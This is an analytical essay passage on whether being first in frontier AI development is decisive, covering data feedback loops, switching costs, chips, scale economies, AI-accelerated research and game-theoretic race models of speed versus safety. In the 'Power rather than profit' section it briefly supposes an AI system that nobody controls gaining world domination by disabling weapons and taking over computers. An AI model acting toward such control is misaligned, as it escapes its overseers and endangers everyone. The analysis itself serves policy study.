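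For the companies already at the frontier, flexibility is probably the weakest of the four late-mover advantages. Any late mover can learn from the front-runner's research, and sometimes from its customers and its trouble with regulators, but it is more flexible only if it has committed itself to less. If Anthropic reaches a capability seven weeks after OpenAI, it still has similar data centres, products and staff. A front-runner that spends an extra month on safety tests is no more flexible afterwards. For an outsider with plenty of money, flexibility may matter more than any other late-mover advantage except free-riding on research. That is a reason for new companies to enter the race, but it gives existing ones little reason to slow down.

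## What could make being first decisive

If customers, chips and researchers stay with the first mover, a late mover can match its model cheaply and still fail to build a comparable business, so the reward for being first remains almost as large.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compares AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those markets also started with a first mover, followed by a rush of competitors and years of losses. Eventually most competitors gave up, and the one or few that remained earned monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra attribute this to economies of scale, network effects, data from users, and customers' reluctance to switch. They think network effects are much weaker in AI, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when other people join. But they add a force that the platforms didn't have, AI that speeds up AI research.

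### Data from users

In a data feedback loop, more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. *Contested Ground* (2025) cites work by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright on how this loop can protect an established company even against a rival with a better product. Search engines are the standard example, since every click shows which result the user wanted. In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) uses Google's search monopoly to argue that a company's market power comes less from the data it already has than from controlling how future data is produced.

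Korinek and Vipra think the loop exists in AI but that user data is not the main source of better models. Developers also train on text from the web, data they buy and data that other models generate. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that so much training data is for sale or free that lack of access to it doesn't currently keep anyone out of the market.

Extra data may also be worth less and less. Korinek and Vipra cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning from data can favour the company that is behind, if the value of additional data falls quickly enough. Suppose each doubling of a developer's data adds 10 points to the quality of its model. One developer has 800 million conversations and its rival has 400 million, so it is 10 points ahead. If each collects another 400 million, the lead falls to

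10 · log₂(1,200 / 800) ≈ 5.8 points

The first developer has to collect twice as much new data as its rival to keep its 10-point lead, so the feedback loop can preserve that lead only while the developer has twice as many users.

The best model has changed hands often since early 2024, even though ChatGPT had the most users throughout, which is also hard to reconcile with a strong feedback loop from users to better models. The loop might be stronger for agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The web contains many finished documents but few records of the days of work behind them, and a developer whose agents do that work can see where they fail.

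### Customers who stay

*Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of learning. A product can learn across users, so that one person's data improves it for everyone, or within a user, so that it gets better for each person the more they use it. If a product learns only within users, a late mover can match what the first mover offers new customers, but not what it offers its existing ones.

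Memory now makes it harder for users to switch chatbots. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, so someone who leaves has to give the new chatbot the same background again. This is not a very high barrier, though, because much of the memory is text that can be moved, and Anthropic offers a tool for importing memories from other chatbots.

Switching costs don't have to be high to matter when the lead changes every few weeks. Suppose a rival's new model would be worth an extra $5 a month to you, and you expect your current provider to match it in seven weeks, the median lead among top models. Switching would gain you about $8 in total, and most people wouldn't spend an evening on it for that. But a business that spends $10 million a year on AI and could get 10 percent more value from the rival would gain about $135,000 over the same seven weeks. If its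 engineers can redirect its software to another model for $50,000, it should switch.

Short technical leads can make consumers more loyal, since there is little point in switching providers for an advantage that will soon disappear. Korinek and Vipra note that flat monthly subscriptions add to this loyalty by discouraging people from signing up with several providers.

Agents could make businesses more like consumers by making them less likely to switch AI providers. A company that lets an agent work in its accounts and code has to give it permissions, write instructions for it, check its work and train staff to supervise it. If redoing all this for a new provider's agent costs $500,000 rather than $50,000, the business in the example would not switch.

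### Chips, power and people

Korinek and Vipra argue that the leading developers have secured scarce inputs early, including chips, proprietary data and researchers. By one estimate in February 2024, Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, so developers were all competing for much the same product. In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory chips that could require up to 900,000 wafers a month, by some estimates around 40 percent of world output. The letters show how much of an input one company might try to reserve, though they are not purchases.

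Having more chips also helps a company attract researchers, and vice versa. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments and have good colleagues, so Korinek and Vipra expect that a newcomer would have to pay a premium to hire them away. Training more researchers takes years, so in the short run higher salaries mostly move existing ones between companies.

Buying inputs early helps the first mover only if supplies run out or prices rise before rivals can buy. If OpenAI contracts for chips at the market price and a rival can buy the same chips at the same price, OpenAI has gained no advantage. Electricity could run short in this way, because a new grid connection may take years. But so far the scarce inputs have gone to companies with money, whether or not they were early. xAI had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra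 take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can compete.

Being first may help a developer raise money. Investors may expect the leading developer to stay ahead and so may fund its next data centre, which then helps it stay ahead.

### Economies of scale

Training a frontier model is a huge fixed cost, while using it to answer one more question is cheap. The same model can also check code, plan holidays and edit letters, so its developer can spread the cost of training across many kinds of customers. The more customers the developer has, the less each has to contribute.

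According to Korinek and Vipra, spending on computing for frontier systems grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year. Suppose AI developers together have $30 billion a year left from sales after the cost of serving customers, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $5 billion. The market could support six developers. A year later, staying at the frontier would cost $15.5 billion. If the amount left from sales had doubled to $60 billion, the market could support only three developers. If it had tripled to $90 billion, the market could support five. Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know whether the market or the costs will grow faster, but they connect the rising costs to big technology companies absorbing much of the staff of the startups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai in 2024.

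Economies of scale are a reason to expect few developers, but they reward getting big rather than being first. Google or Meta can use advertising profits to get big in AI without being first. Still, if only three developers can survive, each has a strong reason not to fall to fourth place.

The OECD, which advises mostly rich countries on economic policy, finds that the market for AI models has been dynamic over the past three years, but that structural risks to competition persist elsewhere in the AI supply chain.

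### Users and revenue

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products accounted for 39 percent of spending on generative AI models, and Microsoft's, which used OpenAI's models, accounted for another 30 percent. Google had 7 percent. By September 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and users who compared the top two models side by side preferred OpenAI's to Google's only about 52 percent of the time. OpenAI had lost most of its technical lead but was still well ahead in users and sales.

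ChatGPT has mostly stayed ahead among consumers. By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting about 900 million weekly users for it, and Google was reporting about 750 million monthly users for Gemini. Google had barely closed the gap since the previous autumn.

The revenue figures below support a different conclusion. They are run rates, meaning sales from a recent month or so scaled up to a year.

| When | OpenAI | Anthropic | Basis |
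|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | about $1 billion | The companies |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | about $9 billion | The companies |
| July to August 2026 | over $40 billion | over $65 billion | Press reports |
| Late September 2026 | near $70 billion | – | Press report |

The 2026 figures are much less reliable than the earlier ones. Reuters attributed Anthropic's $65 billion to a single unnamed source, and Axios attributed OpenAI's $70 billion to unnamed sources. Seven weeks before the Axios report, The Business Times had reported that OpenAI had passed $40 billion. OpenAI launched a major model in between, but growth of that size would be extraordinary, so the two figures may measure different things. The developers may also count sales through cloud companies differently.

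Anthropic's revenue went from a sixth of OpenAI's to roughly the same level in under two years, with far fewer consumers. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, especially for writing software. This suggests that being first let OpenAI keep consumers but not businesses.

This evidence is limited. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so hundreds of millions of loyal users are worth less than their number suggests. Many businesses had barely started using AI in 2024, so Anthropic may have gained more customers who were new to AI than customers who left a competitor. Anthropic was also early to offer a coding agent that worked well, though it was not the first to announce one. If its business customers now stay when another company releases a better agent, Anthropic's growth will look more like a first-mover advantage in a new product than evidence against one.

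### When AI speeds up AI research

The mechanisms so far resemble ones in other industries, but the argument that being first in AI could be decisive usually relies on AI speeding up its own development. If a developer's AI makes its researchers faster, the leader gets a better research tool before anyone else does, uses it to build an even better one, and so on. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and expect it to let the leader keep pulling further ahead, as long as progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

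Faster research alone doesn't guarantee that being first is decisive. Suppose two developers each gain one unit of capability a month, and the leader is three months ahead. When a developer's AI reaches a certain level, which we can call zero, it doubles the speed of the developer's research.

| Months after the leader reaches the threshold | Leader | Follower | Gap in capability | Lead in time |
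|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 months |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 months |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 months |
| 12 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 3 months |

The capability gap doubles while the follower approaches the threshold, then stops growing. The lead in time never changes, because the follower goes through the same steps three months later. If research kept accelerating instead of doubling in speed once, the capability gap would keep growing, but the lead would still be three months.

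The larger gap can still make being first more valuable, even though it doesn't make the leader any harder to catch. Customers pay for what a model can do, so a three-month lead may bring in much more money when the model is six units better than when it is three units better.

The lead itself grows only if the follower cannot take the same path at the same speed. The follower may have fewer chips to run its AI researchers on. If its research becomes only 1.5 times as fast, it reaches the leader's six-month level in month 11, five months behind, and the leader's twelve-month level in month 19, seven months behind. The lead would also grow if the follower had been relying on the leader's published research and the leader stopped publishing, or if the leader used its extra income to buy chips the follower needed.

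The economist Parker Whitfill has pointed out that the follower might do better than this. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then sells access to GPT-8. A fast follower could use GPT-8 to build its own GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. In the example, if the leader releases its threshold model after one month, the follower's research doubles in speed from then on. The follower reaches the threshold in month two, and the lead falls from three months to two.

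This differs from distillation because the follower uses the model as a researcher instead of training on its answers. The leader could forbid this in its terms of service, but the ban would be hard to enforce because work on a competing model looks a lot like other programming. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic put in Claude Fable 5 was one attempt, and customers hated it. A leader could also limit how much outsiders use the model or, as with distillation, keep the best version in-house. If AI research needs a lot of computing, the leader may want to keep its chips for its own research anyway.

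A leader that stops releasing its best models keeps more of the feedback for itself. I expect the research mechanism to matter much more then than it does while developers sell nearly all their models.

### From a temporary lead to a lasting one

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models when a head start fades and when it grows. The model has two competing economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its gains compound so strongly that, barring a large outside shock, nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time to matter.

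In the simplest version, the leader has a gap x in the quality of its technology and a gap z in how widely it uses that technology. Once the head start ends, with the signs slightly rearranged, the gaps change at the rates

x′ = −a·x + β·z

z′ = ρ·x − b·z

Here a and b are the speeds at which each gap closes by itself, through imitation for example. β is how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how much better technology widens its use. If a and b are positive, the lead grows when

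βρ > ab

Suppose both gaps close at 20 percent a year, so that ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are each 0.1, their product is 0.01 and even a large lead fades. If they are each 0.3, the product is 0.09, and even a tiny lead grows and can become permanent. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the head start.

Spending on hardware could also make being first decisive. The leader earns more, spends the extra income on chips and data centres, uses more AI, learns from using it and earns more again. A chip shortage slows this cycle, but it can also protect the leader if the follower can't afford the chips it needs.

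The third route is self-improving AI, which makes a negative. A better technology then widens its own lead, and the condition holds automatically.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with randomly chosen values for these quantities. The table gives the results for economies where investment responds quickly.

| Length of head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but less than 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
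|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common, but hardly affects how often the lead fades. Across all the simulations, leaders in the middle category ended up on average only about 30 percent richer than the followers.

These percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Five-eighths of the range for a is negative, so around 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations should include self-improving AI. Of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included it. This means that roughly 78 percent of the simulations with self-improving AI reached that gap, compared with about 5 percent of those without. The two slower routes to dominance are possible in the model, but extreme dominance mostly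 comes from AI that improves itself. The leader doesn't have to keep most of that improvement. Even for the fastest self-improvement in the range, Sytsma assumed that only a quarter of the software speed-up would last as a gap between the two economies, and that the rest would be lost to imitation and other spillovers.

The case is probably weaker for companies than for economies. At the fastest rate in Sytsma's range, half of a technology gap closes in a little over two years, but gaps between AI companies may close faster. If a gap halved every four months, a would be about 2.1, and with b still at 0.2, βρ would have to exceed 0.42. If β and ρ were equal, each would have to exceed about 0.65, and Sytsma's ranges for both run from 0 to 1. A company that falls behind can also borrow or find new investors, as xAI and Meta did in different ways, whereas an economy a hundred times poorer than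 its rival can't raise nearly as much.

### Power rather than profit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more extreme possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a decisive strategic advantage, which an actor has if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor might be a government, a company, or an AI system that nobody controls. It might disable other countries' weapons or take over their computers, and it wouldn't need to win customers.

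Sytsma's report discusses arguments that a decisive advantage doesn't require one sudden leap. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that it could arise even if progress were gradual, and Tom Davidson has argued that one side could come to dominate just by growing much faster than the others.

A lead of months might become militarily important if AI sped up research. If research became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at the old speed. That is a large lead, but countries have often been further behind a rival in some important military technology without being conquered. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and it neither conquered the world nor stopped the Soviet programme. This comparison would be weaker if AI sped up research much more than tenfold, or if the leading country were more willing to use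 its advantage than the United States was.

A company would face an additional obstacle because its government could seize its computers. The company could also hand its advantage to that government, which is partly why governments take an interest. The military version matters mainly to states. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn of an all-out race among states that expect the first to build human-level AI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making countries better able to withstand a rival's success, which would reduce the value of being first.

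### Is research already speeding itself up?

The most direct published measure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate is far from independent, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

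The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because someone has to check what it does and experiments still take time to run on a limited number of chips.

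However, the share rose quickly, from 1 to 26 percent in six months. If it grew by the same number of points over the next six months, it would pass half in early 2027. This is not a forecast, because the remaining work might well be the hardest to hand over. But the absence of a doubling in September 2026 is only weak evidence about what will happen a year later.

How much the leader gains from AI that speeds up research also depends on who else can use it. Several developers have models of about the same quality and sell them to the public, including one another's engineers. As long as that continues, such AI speeds up research for all of them, and the leader gets only a slightly earlier start.

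### How large the advantage is now

The reward for being first with one new model is probably large in dollars but modest compared with a top developer's sales. Suppose a developer sells to businesses at a rate of $65 billion a year, and having the best model raises its sales by 10 percent for seven weeks. That adds about $875 million, before the cost of serving the customers. If half of the extra business then stays for another year, it adds $3.25 billion. The 10 percent and the half are guesses, but the example shows that most of the reward depends on whether customers stay after the lead has gone. Most of the cost to a developer that loses first place by testing for longer depends on this too.

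The reward for being first with a new kind of product can be much larger. OpenAI still has the most consumers four years after launching ChatGPT, long after others matched the model behind it. Such openings are rare, and a company can be first and still not get the reward, as Cognition was with coding agents. But nobody knows in advance which release will be the next ChatGPT, so developers may reasonably treat each new kind of product as if it could be.

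The second premise, that late-mover advantages keep the reward small, is therefore about half right. Late-mover advantages keep the technical lead short, but they have done much less to draw consumers away from the first mover. It is too early to say whether businesses that rely on agents will be as willing to switch as businesses that only buy answers from a model.

AI that speeds up AI research could make being first decisive within a year or two. The worrying sign would be followers taking longer to match each of the leader's advances than the one before, particularly if the leader had also stopped selling its best model. A widening gap in test scores would be weaker evidence, because faster research widens that gap even if followers stay three months behind.

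## Race models: how the size of the advantage changes safety choices

Economists and game theorists have built simple mathematical models of races in which competitors choose between speed and safety. They assume that each competitor does what is best for itself, given what the others do, and work out how careful everyone will be. The first-mover advantage is one of the inputs, so researchers can shrink it and see whether safety improves, which nobody can do with real developers.

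### When a rival's win is almost as good as your own

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety level.

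A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and the team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0. Enmity is therefore the first-mover advantage in this model, although it can include dislike of a rival as well as lost money.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable both are, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, its rival can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Doing so would earn the rival about s − Δ, whereas staying behind earns it s(1 − e). The rival therefore stays behind as long as

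s ≤ Δ / e

and the leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this, up to 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

This is the 2019 inference in its simplest form. Halving the advantage doubles the leader's safety level, and the danger reaches zero while some advantage remains. But the size of the lead matters just as much. If the teams are exactly level, both abandon safety at any enmity above zero, because even the smallest cut in safety is enough to win.

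Knowing more about one's rivals can therefore increase the risk of disaster, as the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* reports. Suppose each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1, and enmity is 0.5. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose complete safety. If both know everything, the formula above gives an average disaster risk of 42 percent, because a team that knows its rival is almost equally capable knows that a small cut in safety will decide the race. Frontier developers are closer to the second case, since they can test one another's released models.

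The model assumes that the first AI is powerful enough to settle the race. It also doesn't explain why the competitors invest at all, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

### When the prize is far away

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes second place worth more, because competitors also earn money during the race. A race lasts W rounds. Two teams share market revenue b in each round, and whoever finishes first takes a prize B. A team that ignores safety avoids a cost c and moves s times as fast, but it loses everything with probability p. It may also be caught being unsafe, in which case it loses that round's revenue. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more rather than calculate the best move.

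The first-mover advantage here is the prize, and its effect depends on how large it is per round (B/W) compared with ordinary revenue (b). Han and colleagues call a race "early" if B/W is far larger than b, and "late" if it is far smaller.

In an early race, two safe teams each get half the prize. Two unsafe teams also split it, but they get it s times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − p. Safety is better for both if

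p > 1 − 1/s

Unsafe play can still take over, though. Consider a team that is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one. If the team is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, or three times as much in total, before counting its greater speed and the risk of disaster. Safe play therefore spreads only if

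p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, everyone would do better if all the teams were safe, but unsafe teams win and the others copy them.

Neither formula contains the prize, B, so once the prize is much larger than everything else, making it somewhat smaller changes nothing. In one of their examples, Han and colleagues use revenue of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1, a speed of 1.5, a 60 percent risk of disaster and a 10 percent chance of getting caught. With these values, their payoff formulas imply that always playing safe beats never playing safe only if the prize is worth less than about 0.46 per round, or 46 in total over a race of 100 rounds. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000, so it could fall by 99 percent without making the teams any safer.

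A very long race has the opposite problem. If the prize is too distant to matter and unsafe teams have a 50 percent chance of getting caught in each round, safe play wins at every level of risk. Yet if the risk is below 33 percent, the teams would earn more by all ignoring safety. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases it may be better to encourage risk-taking. However, their measure of welfare averages the competitors' payoffs. They also consider disasters that hurt the other competitors, but a developer's mistake could hurt people outside the race.

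Safety choices also depend on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the same game on different networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Unsafe play became much less common when a few firms competed with many others and most competed with only a few. When every firm had the same number of competitors, the results barely changed. The top AI developers all compete with one another, so the drop in unsafe play probably doesn't apply to them.

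In practice, developers can't know whether they are in an early or a late race. A developer that expects AI to start improving itself next year will behave as if the prize is close, even if it is decades away.

### Releasing before the tests are finished

The model by Choi and colleagues is closer to the decision a frontier developer faces. Two companies have each built an AI system and must choose whether to release it now or test it first. The model has two periods, and a company with a safe system earns a profit of 1 in each period that it has the market to itself. An unsafe system causes a disaster that costs the company L in liability. Each system has a probability λ of being unsafe, and ρ measures how closely the two systems' safety is linked. If ρ is 1, the systems are either both safe or both unsafe.

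A company that releases early finds out by the end of the first period whether its system is safe, and withdraws it if it isn't. A company that waits can run a test, which detects an unsafe system with probability β and never gives a false alarm. If both companies release in the same period, they share the market equally. If one releases early and its system is safe, it keeps a share k of the market after the other company releases, where k is between 1/2 and 1.

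The first-mover advantage is k − ½, the extra market share that a company keeps because it arrived first. Choi and colleagues compare it with the expected result of the first period alone for a company that releases without testing:

Es = (1 − λ) − λL

If Es is negative, releasing early loses money in the first period. The possible compensation comes later. With a perfect test (β = 1), it is worth

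Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

Here δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. The two middle brackets multiply to give the probability that both systems are safe. The companies compete later only in that case, so the extra share has no value otherwise.

A company gains Es + Ep by releasing early if its rival waits, and ½Es + Ep if its rival also releases early, because the two then share the market and the expected loss. When Es is negative, a company therefore has more reason to release early if its rival does too.

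Suppose λ = 0.2, L = 5, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 1. Then

Es = 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

Ep = 0.8 × 0.9 × (k − ½) = 0.72(k − ½)

The table gives a company's expected profit over both periods for three values of k. In each pair, the first figure is for waiting and the second is for releasing early.

| First mover's later share | If the rival waits | If the rival releases early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.44 or 0.31 | 0.37 or 0.34 | Both wait |
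| 70% | 0.44 or 0.38 | 0.30 or 0.34 | Both wait, or both release |
| 85% | 0.44 or 0.49 | 0.19 or 0.34 | Both release |

Whatever its rival does, each company waits if the share is below about 64 percent and releases early if it is above about 78 percent. When both release early, each earns 0.34 when it could have earned 0.44. Early release also carries a 28 percent chance that at least one of the two systems is unsafe, whereas a perfect test would have caught every unsafe system.

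Between 64 and 78 percent, the outcome depends on what each company expects. Both wait if they expect caution, but if each expects the other to release early, both release early and are worse off. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. In this range, a rumour about a rival's release date could start a race without any change in the first-mover advantage.

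This supports the 2019 inference and shows that companies can become cautious even if some of the advantage remains. But the thresholds depend heavily on the other numbers. If the second period counts four times as much as the first, they fall to about 53 and 57 percent. That could easily happen, because a few months of testing is short compared with how long a developer hopes to keep its customers. If liability rises from 5 to 6 instead, the lower threshold becomes 78 percent, and no share is large enough to make early release the better choice whatever the rival does.

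If liability falls to 3, Es is +0.2, and both companies release early even if k is exactly one half. A company with no rival would also release early, because releasing immediately is profitable by itself. A small first-mover advantage therefore leads to safer choices only if a company already loses enough from an unsafe release to want to wait.

### Waiting for a rival's safety record

Competition can also make companies release later than they would if they decided together. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe (ρ = 1), so each company can learn from the other's release whether its own system is safe. The test now misses a fifth of unsafe systems (β = 0.8), L is 5, δ is 1 and λ is 0.22. In each pair of figures, the first is again the profit from waiting and the second is the profit from releasing early.

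| First mover's later share | If the rival waits | If the rival releases early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.19 or 0.11 | 0.35 or 0.23 | Both wait |
| 80% | 0.19 or 0.30 | 0.16 or 0.23 | Both release |

The companies make more money in total if both release early, 0.46 compared with 0.38, because real use reveals more than their imperfect test. Both release early when k is 80 percent, but when k is 55 percent, each would prefer the other to go first. A company that follows a lone first mover expects to earn 0.35, compared with 0.11 for the first mover, which bears the whole cost of learning from real use. Since both wait, neither sees the other's safety record, and both must rely on their own tests.

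This is a late-mover advantage, and here it outweighs the first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues call the result insufficient entry, meaning that fewer companies enter the market early than would maximise their joint profit, though this might still be better for everyone else.

If the companies release early, there is a 22 percent chance of a disaster. If they wait and test separately, at least one of them will miss the danger in 36 percent of the cases in which the systems are unsafe, so the chance of a disaster is 0.22 × 0.36, or about 8 percent. Early release gives society an extra period of a safe system in the other 78 percent of cases. Let S be the benefit of that period to companies and customers together, and D the total damage from a disaster. Society should then prefer the delay if

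0.14D > 0.78S

or if the damage is more than about 5.5 times the benefit. Suppose customers gain as much as the companies do, so that S is 2. The delay is better for society once D is above about 11. If a disaster would cause damage of 20 and the companies would pay only 5 of it, they would see the delay as a costly failure to coordinate when it was actually a good thing.

There is an exception if the second period counts for more than about 2.8 times as much as the first in this example. A disaster after a delay is less likely but then counts for much more, so a large enough potential disaster becomes a reason to release early and find out whether it happens.

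Choi and colleagues also study systems whose safety is only partly linked. Setting both liability and δ to 1, they find that the market goes through three stages as the systems become more dangerous. First the companies release too early, then they hold back more than they would jointly choose, and finally the risk is too high for anyone to want to release early. Above a risk of two-thirds, changing the first-mover advantage no longer moves the market between stages. Linking the systems more closely makes a race to the bottom more likely, because if one system is safe, the other probably is too, and the companies will have to compete later. Better tests have a mixed effect, since both kinds of failure usually occur when tests are moderately accurate.

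The companies in this model choose when to release a system but not how much to spend on safety. Choi and colleagues list safety spending as a question for future research. They also assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent any further harm. That might be true of a rude chatbot, but it is much less plausible for a model that has helped someone make a weapon or for published weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

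### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan models the speed of research rather than the timing of a release, with three developers who choose only how fast to go. When they compete, they use 50 percent of their computing to make AI more capable, and the takeoff to AI that surpasses human scientists lasts 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months.

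Going slower is safer in the model mainly because safety research has longer to build up before the most dangerous stage. Gan measures how much danger one more month of delay would remove and compares it with a hurdle, the least reduction in danger that would make the developers accept the delay. Under a common rule, the hurdle is just the cost of getting the money later, r, which he sets at 0.25 percent a month. A developer in a race has a higher hurdle:

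N·r + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers. Because of the hazard externality, each developer bears only a third of the danger its own speed creates, which raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75 percent.

The rest of the hurdle comes from the contest to be first. Gan assumes that half of the industry's final value goes to the winner as a prize (π = 0.5). The contest sensitivity, κ, is how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning. He sets it at 0.075 a month, so a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The contest adds 7.5 percent a month to the hurdle, bringing the total to about 8.3 percent.

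The first-mover advantage in this model is the product of κ and π, because a large prize doesn't encourage speed if arriving early doesn't help win it. The table shows what happens as κ shrinks.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest twice as strong | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Gan's main case | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest half as strong | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
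| No contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The research shares fall so far because cutting research doesn't slow progress in proportion. Available computing doubles every six months in the model, so a developer that halves its research share takes only 22 months instead of 18. The 6 percent chance of catastrophe in the last row assumes that safety still gets 5 percent of the computing. Also raising that share to 25 percent would lower the chance to about 4 percent.

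The share of the extra danger that the table attributes to the contest depends on which change comes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer must first bear all the danger that its own research creates, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

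The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates is three times as willing to accept danger for better odds of winning. Removing either force also weakens the other, so the force removed first is credited with both reductions. Gan also averages the results over the two orders and repeats the calculation for a world in which racing is less dangerous.

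| Contest's share of the gap | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every developer immediately published all its research on capabilities. No one could get ahead, and everyone's research would advance a shared frontier, so each developer would take account of all the danger it added and slow to the pace of the common rule. This is the extreme case of free-riding, in which the late mover catches up instantly and at no cost. Real publication would do much less. A delay of a few months would restore part of the head start, developers would keep some research private, and foreign competitors could use the published findings too.

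### The assumption behind Gan's result

Gan assumed that racing developers would spend 50 percent of their computing on research, then chose the value of the contest sensitivity, κ, that made them do so. He did not estimate κ from how customers or investors behave. At that speed, a month of delay would remove 8.3 percent. Impatience and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percent, so the contest must account for the rest.

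The importance of the contest is therefore partly an assumption of the method. If developers were hurrying because they enjoyed the work, or because they had promised investors fast growth, the method would still attribute their speed to the prize. Gan acknowledges that the assumed speed largely determines how much of the hurdle he attributes to the contest. The effect on the chance of catastrophe is more of a finding, because it also depends on how the developers would behave without the contest, but it starts from the same assumption.

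Developers might also disagree with Gan about the danger. He reports that if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to make developers spend at least 50 percent on research, even without a contest. Gan uses this to show where his method stops working, but it also implies that developers who put the chance at 10 percent would race at full speed even if being first were worth nothing, because they act on the danger they believe in, whatever the true chance is. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. The surveys weren't specifically about a full-speed race, for which the estimates might well be higher, but they make such a belief quite plausible.

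Gan also leaves out the money developers earn from customers during the takeoff. This revenue might slow them down, because computing power used for research can't serve customers, or speed them up, because a better model attracts more customers.

### Races between states

Abraham and colleagues, at RAND, apply similar reasoning to two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated pace at which it gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, so the first-mover advantage is A − B.

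The countries are more likely to accelerate when the first-mover advantage exceeds the danger they see in accelerating. When the advantage is smaller than that danger, cooperation is more stable, but they may still accelerate.

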